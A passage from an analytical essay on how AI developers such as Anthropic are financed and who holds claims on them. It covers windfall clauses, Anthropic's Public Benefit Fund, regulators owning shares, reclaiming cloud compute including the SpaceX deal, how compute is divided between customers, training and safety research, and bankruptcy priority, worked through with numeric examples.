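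No proposal described above would apply the same method to AI developers. A government could do so by making permission to sell a model abroad conditional on a percentage of the revenue. The government would then collect money long before a 5% shareholder received a dividend, and the developer would owe it even in years when it was struggling to cover its cloud bills.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes a voluntary alternative in which an AI developer promises in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The clause measures profits against world economic output, and the percentage donated rises in brackets, as with income tax. The promise is meant to cost little early on, when no developer knows whether it will earn that much.

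Suppose, for illustration, that a developer promises 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $490 billion and $20 billion on a profit of $600 billion. The clause takes no money from a developer in trouble, because it applies only to very large profits, and profit is counted after the developer has paid suppliers, staff and interest to lenders.

Once a developer has earned such a profit, the donation's rank depends on how the developer promised it. Under a binding contract, the $20 billion is a debt. If the developer collapsed before paying, the recipient would be an unsecured creditor, ahead of the shareholders. A statement on a website would probably give nobody a claim. US courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, although some make exceptions for charities, and a bankruptcy court can cancel obligations that an insolvent company took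 on for nothing in return. A developer that wants its promise to be enforceable should therefore sign a contract while it is solvent and name a recipient that can sue.

The timing of any donation also depends heavily on accounting. A developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres may report little profit for years, so it could become one of the most valuable companies in the world long before the clause required it to donate.

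### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who are worse off because of AI.

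According to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Anthropic has contributed 846.84 million shares and will measure the later steps from the offer price. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $70 billion. But two days later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still described the 5% contribution as a plan, so it is worth checking a company filing before treating the transfer as complete.

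The first extra 2% would become possible at $124.50 a share, 40% above the November 20 closing price of $88.91. The wording on later steps can be read in two ways. If each step is half of the original price, a share price of $249, triple the original, allows four steps and brings the fund to 13%. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the same price allows only two steps and brings the fund to 9%. Under either reading, the board can decline to add anything.

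The fund could start giving much sooner than a windfall clause, since it can raise cash by selling shares even if Anthropic has no profits. The buyers would provide the cash, so a donation would not have to come out of the budget for salaries, compute or safety research. The shares carry no vote while the fund holds them, as Zvi notes, so the fund gives the public no say in how Anthropic is run.

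The public has a weaker legal claim than the name "public benefit fund" suggests. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the fund's Anthropic shares would rank last and probably be worth nothing. The fund might still have cash from earlier sales, but Anthropic's ownership of the fund is an asset, so Anthropic's creditors could try to reach whatever the fund had not given away or promised to others. A charity with a signed grant agreement might have a claim on the fund, but a worker who merely belonged to a group the fund hoped to help would not.

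A charitable foundation would have offered more certainty, because US foundations generally have to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year and limited liability companies do not. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future", according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company so that it could switch between forms of giving, and has promised more details about how the fund will be governed.

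Elon Musk suggested skipping the fund and "giving the shares directly to the public", The National reports. Recipients would then own property that Anthropic's board could not redirect, but their rank would not improve, because they would still be shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard. Those gifts will also be worth less if the share price falls.

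### Sharing gains and paying for harm

Sanders argues that the public should share in AI companies' wealth because the companies built their models on the whole population's creative work. Critics of a stake can fairly ask why ordinary taxes, which already give the public a share, aren't enough. The best answer is that a tax on profits would have raised little from AI developers during years when investors were bidding up the value of their shares by hundreds of billions of dollars. A shareholder benefits from that rise immediately, at least on paper.

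Zuckerman objects that the best-known sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's, invest surplus money, often from oil, while the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. That is a strong objection to the government buying a stake, but a much weaker one to Altman's plan or Sanders's bill, under which companies would hand over the shares. Norway also uses its fund to spread its wealth beyond oil, across thousands of companies, whereas a US fund that held only AI shares would tie more of the public's money to one industry.

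Some people might also want a public claim to pay for harm from AI. Common shares are badly suited to this, because if an accident leaves a developer owing more in damages than it is worth, the state's shares become worthless just when the state needs money for the victims. A royalty of $2 billion a year, kept in a separate account for ten years before the accident, would still leave $20 billion plus any investment returns. The state could instead sell shares in good years and save the proceeds, but it would have to sell before the accident, and officials who had seen a worrying safety test would face awkward questions about the sale. CBS News reports that Trump has said he worried about insider-trading charges if the government invested in Nvidia.

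### A regulator that owns shares

The main objection to public stakes is that the government would profit from the success of companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries, but the committee acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" and called for clearer ethics rules.

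A government that owned shares in an AI developer could face a conflict of interest over a single release. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $75 billion. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model and the share price fell by 10%, the government would lose $7.5 billion on paper. The usual safeguards, non-voting shares and no board seat, keep the government from running the company, but the government's regulatory decisions would still affect the value of its shares.

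Defenders of a stake can fairly reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company. Federal tax takes 21% of a US company's taxable profits, a larger share than a 5% owner could expect. But the tax also applies to a developer's rivals, so it gives the government no reason to prefer one of them. Altman's version, with a 5% stake from each leading developer, would partly solve this problem, because the government would have little reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. It would still gain from protecting both against newcomers, and from avoiding safety rules that lowered profits across the industry. An independent manager who could not speak to regulators would do more to reduce favouritism between companies than to reduce the incentive to avoid safety rules, because officials would still know what the fund owned.

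The other serious worry is that lenders would expect the government to rescue a company it partly owned, and so might lend more, at lower rates, to a developer that could not otherwise afford the debt. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a wealth fund partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Legally, a shareholder does not have to pay a company's debts, and the government could state in advance that it would not. Governments also rescue companies in which they own no stake. In 2008 the United States shored up hundreds of banks and other financial institutions, and it acquired its stakes in them as part of the rescue.

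Bond prices could help show whether a 5% stake would lead lenders to expect government help. If a developer gave the government shares without being paid for them, it would gain no cash, so a sharp fall in its borrowing costs compared with similar companies would suggest that lenders now expected help. A deal like Intel's would be harder to interpret, because the government's money would also make the company's debt safer.

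## Who can use, withhold or take back the computers

A developer with plenty of cash can still lose the computers it needs. Suppose its safety team must test a new model before release, and the test needs 10,000 chips for a week. If the cloud supplier has given those chips to another customer and other suppliers have none to spare, the developer can't run the test on time, whatever it offers to pay. It might win damages from the supplier a year later, too late for the test.

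A first claim on compute, meaning a right to use machines before anyone else, therefore differs in value from a high place in the repayment order. Several parties can have power over one machine, including the company that owns it, the landlord of the building and whoever guaranteed the rent. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) shows how much Anthropic depends on such parties. The company spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

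### Suspending service

A cloud provider's quickest remedy for an unpaid bill is to suspend the customer's access. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it do this by giving notice, and the customer continues to owe fees during the suspension. A customer as large as Anthropic negotiates its own terms and may get more time to pay.

A provider owed $50 million can shut down machines that earn a developer $500 million a month, without going to court or selling any collateral. It can do this even to a solvent developer, for example one that disputes a bill.

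Even a developer that pays every bill can lose machines if its supplier defaults. The chip-rental company CoreWeave pledged both its chips and its customer contracts as collateral for a $7.5 billion loan, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). Lenders who took over such a company would usually want to keep a paying customer, but unless they had agreed to honor that customer's contract, they might prefer to sell the chips or raise the price.

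### Ending the contract

SpaceX can take computing capacity back from Anthropic even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong, because either company can end their agreement on 90 days' notice. Later amendments kept that right but changed the first date on which either company can use it.

| Terms | Monthly fee at full capacity | First possible notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX filing, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | No waiting period mentioned | 90 days after notice |
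| SpaceX prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic filing, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | January and March 2027, under two agreements | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The May terms come from the text that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes, and the later terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, made the terms less clear in late May by calling the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter". *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that SpaceX amended its prospectus days later to add an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant.

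Explaining why SpaceX wanted a short term, Musk wrote, "If compute gets super tight, we might need it back at some point", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but a post on X gives much less protection than a longer notice period. SpaceX trains its own models, so it would be most tempted to reclaim the machines during a shortage, when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace.

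Doing so would put much of SpaceX's revenue at risk. A single customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other users for the capacity, as part of its argument that it did not depend on the contract and so did not have to publish it. The monthly fee has since more than doubled, and Google, another large customer, pays SpaceX only about $920 million a month. Replacing Anthropic at $3.1 billion a month would be harder than the June letter implied, unless SpaceX wanted the machines for itself.

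Anthropic could not quickly replace SpaceX either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of other computing arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone has a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Its firmer long-term contracts come to about $45.8 billion over the year to that date, or $3.8 billion a month, not much more than SpaceX's $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX probably accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's computers than of its spending on them, because Anthropic pays more for short-term compute, but losing SpaceX would still leave a large gap.

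The research firm PitchBook nevertheless raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 because of the SpaceX deal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges that the supplier is a direct competitor and that both sides have the same right to exit. Those two facts are good reasons for a lower score, because they mean a competitor can take back the extra machines Anthropic gained.

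Amazon and Google also compete with Anthropic, though their contracts last longer. Anthropic warns investors that big cloud providers could favour their own products when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A provider could do that without ending a contract, for instance by giving its own researchers the newest chips first. Whether Anthropic could object would depend on how precisely the contract specified the machines and delivery dates.

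### Repossessing the chips

A lessor owns the chips, so it can normally take them back if the customer stops paying. A lender with chips as collateral has a similar right after a default. US commercial law also lets both disable equipment where it stands and sell it from there, if they can do so without a breach of the peace. If the developer files for bankruptcy, the filing normally stops repossession for a time.

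The chips may be worth much less to the owner than to the developer. They are often in a third party's building, and the owner may need the landlord's permission to enter. A buyer who wants to move them needs another building with enough power and cooling, both of which are scarce. To avoid moving them, the buyer has to make a deal with the landlord, who can ask for part of the savings. The landlord has reason to agree because converting an AI data centre to ordinary computing is expensive and complex, as Quinn Emanuel explains.

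Chips lose value while the parties bargain. If a $100 rack of chips loses 30% of its value a year, a six-month dispute costs the owner about $16, plus any rent, power and legal fees. CoreWeave had to start repaying its $7.5 billion loan in January 2026, when the market value of its chips was falling sharply.

Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, thinks lenders are too pessimistic about finding a second customer for the chips. He points to Spirit Airlines, which cancelled all its flights in May. By November a charter airline had taken delivery of the first of three former Spirit planes, Observer reports. Blackstone's funds hold $9 billion of the junior debt on Anthropic's chips, so Gray has a financial interest in the argument. Chips are also harder to place with a new customer than planes. Many airlines can fly an A320 from many airports, while fewer companies can use the Google-designed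 chips that Anthropic leases, and a six-month wait takes up more of a chip's useful life than a plane's.

Gray's view is most plausible if one developer fails while demand for compute is strong. Competitors short of machines would then bid for the chips, perhaps along with the building and power contract. If the developer fails because demand for AI has collapsed, its competitors will be trying to get rid of machines too. A lender should therefore estimate a resale price for each case rather than assume today's shortage will last.

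Lenders to SpaceX worry that their collateral could end up in space. SpaceX is leasing Nvidia chips through financing that has since grown to about $44 billion, and it also plans to put data centres in orbit. Nobody could realistically repossess a chip from a satellite. SpaceX has promised to use the chips only on Earth, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, it is unclear whether the signed contract contains that promise. The lease does require SpaceX to pay for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete, which helps the lenders, but they would need the chips most if SpaceX couldn't pay.

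### Taking over the lease

A guarantor may prefer to take over a lease and keep the machines running. Observer reports that if Anthropic defaults on its chip leases, Broadcom can take them over instead of covering part of the senior lenders' loss after a sale.

Suppose Anthropic still owes $100 of rent and the racks would sell for $60. Broadcom guarantees only $72.50, so covering the shortfall would cost it $12.50. If Broadcom took over the lease instead, it would owe the whole $100 but could rent the machines to someone else. Leaving aside running costs and the timing of payments, the takeover would cost Broadcom less than covering the shortfall if the new customer paid more than $87.50. At $95, for example, the takeover would cost it $5.

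The lenders would be glad to have Broadcom as a tenant, but Anthropic's researchers might lose their machines to another customer's project. Broadcom could also rent the machines back to Anthropic at whatever price it chose, and Anthropic would find it hard to refuse if it had no other machines.

A lease takeover can put a developer's competitor in control of the data centre it uses. Google guaranteed leases that the computing company Fluidstack signed for a data centre in upstate New York. If Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent, Google must either pay a termination fee or take over the leases, according to Quinn Emanuel. If it took over the leases, any other AI developer using the building would depend on Google for space. A list of claims on a developer's compute should therefore include those held by its suppliers' guarantors as well as by its own.

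### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The US government can sometimes take priority over a developer without owning or leasing anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to perform contracts for national defence before their other work. Officials do this with a "rated order", a purchase order that carries a priority rating. Orders rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before ordinary orders. A supplier must normally accept a rated order it can fill, and must postpone other work if that is the only way to deliver on time.

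If a cloud company had rented out all of its 100,000 chips and received a rated order for 20,000, it might have to take 20,000 away from ordinary customers for the length of the order. The act protects suppliers from damages for breaking other contracts to comply, so a developer that lost its machines might get no compensation from the cloud company. The government would still pay for the service, and its priority in using the machines wouldn't improve its rank in a bankruptcy.

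The act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of services is probably broad enough to include cloud computing. Machines that a developer keeps for its own research are a harder case, because the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it has provided only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The government could more easily defend an order for access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than one for Anthropic's training machines. Officials could try to avoid a rejection by sending the order to the cloud company that owns the machines.

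Congress has to keep renewing the priority power. A 2018 renewal lasted until September 30, 2025, and a later extension added a year, so orders that rely on the power after September 2026 depend on another renewal. Older laws let the military put some orders first even if the act lapses, but they were written for goods and fit cloud services less well.

The Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 because it wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk instead of issuing an order. The dispute was over the terms of sale for Claude, and the government did not ask for Anthropic's computers. A power to have certain orders filled first probably can't make a company sell a version of its product that it doesn't offer.

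A rated order for computing time is a more straightforward use of the act. A rated order from the military might displace a developer's safety tests. But officials could also use one to get computing time for testing whether models help people build weapons, if they judged those tests necessary for national defence.

### Customers, training or safety research

When a developer loses capacity, its managers decide who inside the company goes without. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of it. Of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most about 27% went to serving paying customers and up to 7% to free access. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

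By Anthropic's figure, safety used 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July. If that share held for the whole period, safety would account for about 4% of the total. The next table divides 100 units of compute in those proportions and shows what could happen if Anthropic lost 20 of them.

| Decision | Paying customers | Free access | Training and other work | Safety research |
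|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 27 | 7 | 62 | 4 |
| Cut everything equally | 21.6 | 5.6 | 49.6 | 3.2 |
| Protect paying customers, cut the rest equally | 27 | 5.1 | 45 | 2.9 |
| End free access and safety research first | 27 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Protect paying customers and safety research | 27 | 0 | 49 | 4 |

Cutting safety research would not make up much of the loss because the programme is too small. Ending it would save 4 of the 20 units, and training would still lose 9. Protecting it in full would take another 4 from training. Managers who cut safety first would therefore badly damage the safety programme for a modest gain elsewhere.

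Developers might still make safety research wait for computers, because serving customers and training models seem more pressing. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in one half-year, and it needs that revenue to pay its suppliers. The case for training is also strong. Zvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Safety researchers can rarely point to lost sales or a delayed product if their experiment waits a month.

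The type of chip also matters. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one may need work before it runs well on another. If SpaceX took back its Nvidia chips, a safety team whose tools ran only on Nvidia chips would be worse off than the table suggests, even if managers gave it an equal share of the remaining chips.

Anthropic's board formally has the final say. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty lets them reserve computers for safety research even if that reduces profit, but it doesn't require them to reserve a minimum amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so safety researchers who lost their computers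 and members of the public could not.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and could replace any who neglected safety. But Zvi concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if employees support them. In practice, a safety team's access to compute probably depends on a few executives, who also have to serve customers and pay suppliers.

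## Working out who is paid in a bankruptcy

When a developer files for bankruptcy, cloud companies and chip owners lose much of their power to cut off or repossess the machines it uses. The filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits, debt collection and repossessions. A cloud company that could have suspended service over an unpaid $50 million bill before the filing now generally needs the court's permission to do so. The developer has to pay for the computing it uses after filing, but the old bill is left to be settled later with its other debts.

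The stay normally protects only the companies that file. If the two Anthropic subsidiaries that lease the Broadcom chips filed and their parent did not, the chips' owner could still demand rent from the parent under its guarantee. Regulators can keep enforcing safety laws during the stay, but they usually have to wait with other creditors to collect a fine. If SpaceX had sent a cancellation notice before the filing, the notice period would probably keep running, and the developer could still lose SpaceX's capacity.

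A lender can ask the court to lift the stay if its collateral is losing value and the developer does nothing to make up for the loss. If $25 billion of chips lose 30% of their value in a year, for example, the developer may have to pay the lender about $625 million a month to keep them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in United Savings Association v. Timbers (1988), the developer normally owes no interest for the delay if the debt is larger than the chips' value.

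### The payment order

A bankrupt company can liquidate under chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, in which case a trustee sells everything. It can also use chapter 11, under which its managers usually stay in charge while they negotiate a plan to repay creditors or sell the business. The Code, which forms title 11 of the U.S. Code, ranks the claims in roughly this order:

| Order | Claim | Example at an AI developer | Main sections |
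|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secured claims, up to the value of the collateral | A loan backed by chips | 506 |
| 2 | Costs of the case | Lawyers, and cloud service used after the filing | 503, 507 |
| 3 | Other priority claims | Some unpaid wages and taxes | 507 |
| 4 | Ordinary unsecured claims | Cancelled cloud contracts, bonds, damages to injured people | 502, 726 |
| 5 | Subordinated claims | Notes whose holders agreed to wait | 510 |
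| 6 | Shares | Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares | 726 |

Priority for wages covers only what an employee earned in the 180 days before the filing, up to $17,150. An AI researcher on $500,000 a year who was owed one month's pay would have a claim of about $41,700. The first $17,150 would have priority, and the remaining $24,500 or so would rank with the cloud companies' claims.

People a company has injured get no such priority. Section 507 makes one exception, for people killed or hurt by a drunk driver or boat operator, and it would not help someone harmed by an AI system. In a liquidation under section 726 (reproduced by ABI, an association of insolvency professionals), creditors with priority collect first and ordinary unsecured creditors next. Fines and punitive damages come after both, so a state that had fined a developer for breaking an AI safety law would often collect nothing.

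Creditors of the same rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. Without that rule, the fastest creditors would take everything, according to a guide from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. In chapter 11, a group of creditors can vote for a plan that pays it less than its rank allows. If the group votes against the plan, the absolute-priority rule normally lets it insist that nobody ranked below it receives anything until it has been paid in full.

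### A $60 billion example

Suppose a developer fails with assets worth $60 billion, including $25 billion of chips. It owes $40 billion to a lender that holds the chips as collateral. One company owes all the debts, and no insurer or guarantor pays any of them.

The lender takes the $25 billion from the chips, which leaves $35 billion for everyone else. Of that, $3 billion goes to the costs of the case and $2 billion to wages and taxes. The remaining $30 billion is split among $100 billion of unsecured claims, so each unsecured creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar. The last column shows what would happen if injured people ranked ahead of the other unsecured creditors.

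| Claim | Owed ($ billions) | Paid under current law | Paid if injured people ranked ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip lender, secured part | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Costs of the case | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wages and taxes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip lender, shortfall | 15 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Cloud companies' damages | 60 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Bonds | 10 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Injured people | 15 | 4.5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **130** | **60** | **60** |

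Under current law, the injured people lose $10.5 billion of the $15 billion they are due. Ranking them ahead of the other unsecured creditors would pay them in full and cut what those creditors receive to about 18 cents on the dollar. The cloud companies would bear $7.4 billion of the cost because they hold most of those creditors' claims.

How much the injured people are paid also depends on demand for computers. The cloud companies' $60 billion claim might be $100 billion in minimum payments less $40 billion they earn by renting the machines to other customers. If strong demand raised that rental income to $80 billion, their claim would fall to $20 billion, and the injured people would get $7.5 billion. If nobody wanted the machines, the claim would be the full $100 billion, and the injured people would get $3.2 billion. A cloud company might also argue that a take-or-pay contract entitles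 it to the whole minimum, whatever it earns from other customers.

Landlords are in a weaker position, because section 502 caps what they can claim for the years left on a lease of land or buildings. For a long lease, the cap is roughly the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years' rent, plus any rent already overdue. A landlord with 20 years left at $1 billion a year could claim about $3 billion. The cap doesn't apply to cloud companies' service contracts, so they may argue that a contract for computing in a particular building is for a service and not a lease. Each extra dollar they can claim reduces the share left for injured people.

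### Loans made during the case

A bankrupt developer often needs to borrow money to keep running until it finds a buyer. Few lenders would agree to be paid last, so section 364 lets the court give new lenders higher priority. A new lender can rank with or ahead of the other costs of the bankruptcy case, or take collateral that isn't already pledged to someone else. If the developer can't borrow any other way, the court can even put the new lender ahead of an existing lender on the same collateral, but only if the existing lender is protected against loss.

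In the example above, a new $5 billion loan that ranked ahead of unsecured creditors would help them only if it raised the value of the business by more than $5 billion plus interest and fees. If the developer spent the money and found no buyer willing to pay more, unsecured creditors would be left with $25 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar, and the injured people's share would fall from $4.5 billion to $3.75 billion.

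New lenders usually set a budget that limits how the developer may spend the loan. If that budget kept the models online for customers but left out testing, safety staff would have a serious problem, because the court would probably focus on whether the business could survive long enough to be sold. Safety staff would need to object early, since the developer usually asks for the loan within days of filing.

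### Keeping or rejecting a lease

A bankrupt company can choose which of its leases and unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must pay what it already owes or show that it will do so promptly, and show that it can make the later payments, under section 365 of the U.S. Code, *Executory contracts and unexpired leases*. It cannot keep only part of a contract, and courts generally accept a sensible business reason for the choice, according to DailyDAC's *The ABCs of ABCs, Business Bankruptcy, & Corporate Restructuring/Insolvency*.

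If the company rejects a lease, the owner takes the equipment back and gets an unsecured claim for its losses. Suppose a developer is $2 billion behind on its chip rent when it files. If it keeps the lease, the owner collects the full $2 billion. If it rejects the lease and unsecured creditors get 30 cents on the dollar, the owner collects $600 million of that. An owner whose equipment the developer can't do without therefore recovers more than other unsecured creditors, even though the Code does not rank its overdue rent any higher.

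Under the U.S. Code, a developer in chapter 11 can wait until the court approves a plan to decide whether to keep leased equipment such as chips, unless the court sets an earlier date. It normally has to start paying the rent on that equipment after 60 days. For a leased commercial building, it has only 120 days to decide, and the court can add 90 more without the landlord's consent. A developer that rents both might have to commit to a data centre before it knows whether it will keep the chips inside.

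### Whether SpaceX would go on paying

Investors in SpaceX's chip financing depend on SpaceX keeping its lease. The rating agency KBRA rated the main bonds A-, and Moody's rated them A3, one step above SpaceX's own rating. According to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*, the agencies relied partly on "hell-or-high-water" clauses, which require SpaceX to pay whatever happens to the chips. The higher rating implies that SpaceX would keep paying the rent even if it could not pay all its other debts.

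The clauses do not guarantee that, because a bankrupt SpaceX could reject the whole lease. The bondholders would then depend on the value of the chips and an unsecured claim.

SpaceX would have a better reason to keep paying if it needed the chips and could not replace them more cheaply. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that each rent payment covers interest plus 5% of the financed cost. SpaceX pays quarterly for five years, according to Tom's Hardware, so 20 payments repay the whole sum. An earlier *SpaceX Anleihe* article put the equipment's cost at about $47.3 billion, including a $7 billion advance payment from SpaceX. On those figures, there was about $117 of equipment for every $100 of debt.

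After two years, SpaceX would still owe $60 of each $100. If the equipment lost 30% of its value a year, it would then be worth about $57, and SpaceX would gain little by rejecting the lease and renting similar chips elsewhere. If it lost 50% a year, it would be worth about $29, and SpaceX could demand a much lower rent by threatening to return the equipment.

KBRA (2025) reported that Spirit Airlines had agreed with one lessor to reject leases on 27 planes and planned to return another 87. KBRA also warned that Spirit might keep other leases only at lower rents. After Spirit shut down, KBRA (2026) expected all the airline's leased planes to go back to their owners. In *AI Compute Financings* (2026), KBRA applies similar reasoning to chips and asks whether customers would still use them at an attractive price after the original contract.

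Bond prices give the agencies' view little support. El Cronista reports that the main lease-backed bonds yielded about 8.3%, while SpaceX's ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded about 7.2%. If investors had been confident that the lease would be paid first, they might have accepted the lower yield for the lease-backed bonds too. But the deal was very large and of a new kind, and a CreditSights analyst thought the arrangers had deliberately set a generous yield to attract traditional investors.

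SpaceX would probably keep paying rent on these chips if it got into financial trouble while chips were scarce and these were still among the fastest available. If it failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the bondholders should expect it to return the chips or insist on a lower rent.

### A true lease or a disguised loan

A bankrupt company can ask the court to treat a lease as a loan, whatever the contract calls it. If the court agrees, the chips belong to the bankrupt company, and the company that leased them out is a lender with the chips as collateral. In the $60 billion example, suppose the $40 billion was rent due under a lease. To keep the chips under a true lease, the developer would have to pay the full $40 billion over time. If the court treated the lease as a loan, the developer could keep them by paying their $25 billion value, with interest, and 30 cents on the dollar for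 the other $15 billion. That comes to $29.5 billion before interest.

Nearly every state uses the test in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business transactions. A lease that the customer can't cancel counts as a loan if any of these is true:

- The lease lasts for the equipment's whole useful life.
- The customer must buy the equipment or rent it for the rest of that life.
- The customer can renew for the rest of that life for little or nothing.
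- The customer can buy the equipment for little or nothing.

If none of them is true, the court looks at the whole deal, especially whether the owner could expect to get back something of real value.

Under the test, a lease does not become a loan just because the rent repays the full financed cost with interest, as SpaceX's does, or because the customer must pay for repairs or bear the risk of damage. The chips' expected value after five years and who gets them then matter more. If $100 of chips would still be worth $20 and had to go back to the owner, the owner would have a good case that the deal is a true lease. If the parties expected the chips to be worthless by then, the lease would use up their whole useful life, and a court should treat it as a loan.

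Investors' assumptions could become evidence on this point. The earlier *SpaceX Anleihe* article quotes Kyra Fecteau, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, as saying that chip financings usually repay the debt in full during their term. That protects lenders from a poor resale price, but also suggests they don't expect the chips to be worth much when the term ends.

A chip owner can lose much more if it has not filed a public notice of its interest and a court treats its lease as a loan. The bankrupt company can then usually cancel the owner's right to the chips as collateral. In the example, the owner's whole $40 billion claim would become unsecured. That would leave $55 billion for $125 billion of unsecured claims, so each unsecured creditor would get 44 cents on the dollar. The injured people would get $6.6 billion instead of $4.5 billion. Most owners file the notice as a precaution,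 even if they are sure they have a true lease.

### Start-up investors who rank ahead of shareholders

Young AI companies often raise money through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. In August 2025 a Texas bankruptcy court ruled that investors still waiting for their shares in Rhodium, a failed bitcoin miner, were creditors rather than shareholders. They ranked behind the ordinary unsecured creditors but ahead of common shareholders, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

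The agreements promised investors their money back if Rhodium closed down. Rhodium cited a sentence saying the agreements should "operate like standard Common Stock" in that event. The court gave more weight to the detailed terms that followed, which ranked repayment behind Rhodium's debts and ahead of its common stock.

The ruling was worth a lot to the investors because Rhodium had more than enough assets to pay its ordinary creditors. The court approved a plan that included a $185 million deal with Rhodium's landlord for nearly all of Rhodium's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025). The investors could recover more than $85 million, over 98% of their claims, according to Akin (2026), the law firm that represented them. In the $60 billion example, such investors would get nothing, because the unsecured creditors ahead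 of them collect only 30 cents on the dollar.

Other start-ups' investors can't count on the same result. Jarashow, Bazian and Lathrop, of the law firm Goodwin Procter, note that Rhodium had changed the standard agreement, which ranks investors equally with holders of preferred shares. A court could reasonably treat investors under the standard form as shareholders. Of two earlier chapter 11 plans, one put such investors above the shareholders and the other put them level with common stock. The Rhodium decision does not bind other courts, and Rhodium appealed it in September 2025.

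Rhodium also argued that section 510 ranked the investors with common shareholders. That section covers claims to undo a purchase of securities or recover damages from it, but the court found that these investors only wanted what their contracts promised. The section could well apply to someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 and later sued the company for hiding a safety problem. If Anthropic went bankrupt, that claim would rank with common shares, behind the claims of people injured by the safety problem.

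### Selling the models

A developer's most valuable property may be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to work. A bankrupt developer can sell them under section 363, usually free of old debts and claims. Unlike a data centre, weights can be copied, so the developer could sell them to several buyers. But each buyer might pay less if its rivals also had the model, and every extra copy would need protection from theft.

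The buyer may not get everything it needs to run or improve the model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, describes companies that adapt someone else's model or rent access to one, and so have little to sell without the supplier's consent. The paper excludes companies that develop and provide their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Such a developer has more to sell, but it may still depend on licensed data, software and patents.

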